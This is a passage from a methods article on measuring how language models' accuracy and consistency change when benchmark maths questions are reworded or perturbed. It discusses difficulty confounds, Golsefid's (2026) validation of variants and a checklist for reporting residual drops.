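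In one example, Qwen3-8B solved the original problem, which 75% of the reference models failed. On the seven rewordings, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times, and no answer the program could read twice. Of the 21 pairs of answers, one pair of right answers and three pairs of wrong ones agree, so its inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81.

The average rank correlation between inconsistency and difficulty was 0.53 on one collection and 0.56 on the other. It was still 0.49 among problems that the model had solved in their original form. The correlation was weaker, from 0.24 to 0.48, on tests of reading, deduction and general knowledge. The models in the maths experiments are now old.

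Part of this link may not come from rewording. When the researchers asked the unchanged question seven times with random sampling, a measure of how much the answers varied correlated with difficulty at about 0.51 on both collections. A model is often unsure about hard problems, so any second attempt may give a different answer. Unlike *JudgeSense*, they did not subtract this variation. Unreadable answers also count as disagreement, and hard problems may produce more of them. Because a language model checked the rewordings, some may also have made the hard problems harder.

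Still, the result is a reason not to report one residual drop for a whole benchmark. Awkward phrasing may make a model fail a question near the limit of its ability but not one it is nearly certain of. A strong model can therefore look robust on GSM8K, where the questions are easy for it, and brittle on harder questions. *LPDS* found the same tendency within single templates, where accuracy generally fell as the estimated difficulty of the versions rose. Researchers can show this variation by reporting the residual drop separately for easy, medium and hard questions, with the levels based on people or on other models. Discarding the hardest items during matching would hide it.

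### Checking variants before scoring them

None of this analysis helps if the variants are faulty. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) checked every variant before counting any tested model's answers. A language model altered the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. Six of these, including paraphrases, misspellings, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions, were meant to leave the answer unchanged. The seventh made the question unanswerable, so the correct response was to say so.

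A program first checked that each variant still contained the important quantities. For four kinds of alteration, a language model then checked that the new text still implied the original. For most kinds, another model judged whether the meaning had survived or the added text was irrelevant. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed (79%). Golsefid also recorded each variant's measured severity instead of the one requested, so a variant generated at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2.

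This is better than reviewing questions after models have failed them, because the tested models' failures cannot influence which variants are kept. But the checks concern meaning, and a variant can keep its meaning and still be harder. For most kinds of variant, severity is based on the share of characters changed, which doesn't measure difficulty either. A heavily misspelled question may slow people down too. Golsefid acknowledges that people have not yet validated the language models' judgements.

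The results also depend on the choice of scale. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its own score on the originals, so that models of different ability are comparable. For o4-mini, which started at 98%, the threshold is 78%, a fall of 2.6 logits. For phi4-mini, which started at 72%, it is 58%, a fall of only 0.6 logits. The weaker model therefore "collapses" after a much smaller increase in difficulty. Of the four models tested, all now old, the two stronger ones (o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) stayed above their thresholds on every answer-preserving alteration except conflicting instructions, where all four fell below.

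### A checklist

- Name the skill being tested, and state what a robust solver would score on the altered items.
- Check that the variants are valid and as hard as the controls, using evidence other than the tested models' answers.
- Apply the same filters, prompts and graders to both sets.
- Control for features of the question, never for features of the model's answer.
- Report how many items the matching discarded and how they differ from those that remain.
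- Give the residual drop in points and in logits, separately for easy and hard items.
- Compare in pairs where possible, resample whole templates, and correct for every comparison made.
- Before calling a drop zero, test it against a margin chosen in advance.
- Run the whole analysis once on two unaltered sets, where it should find nothing.
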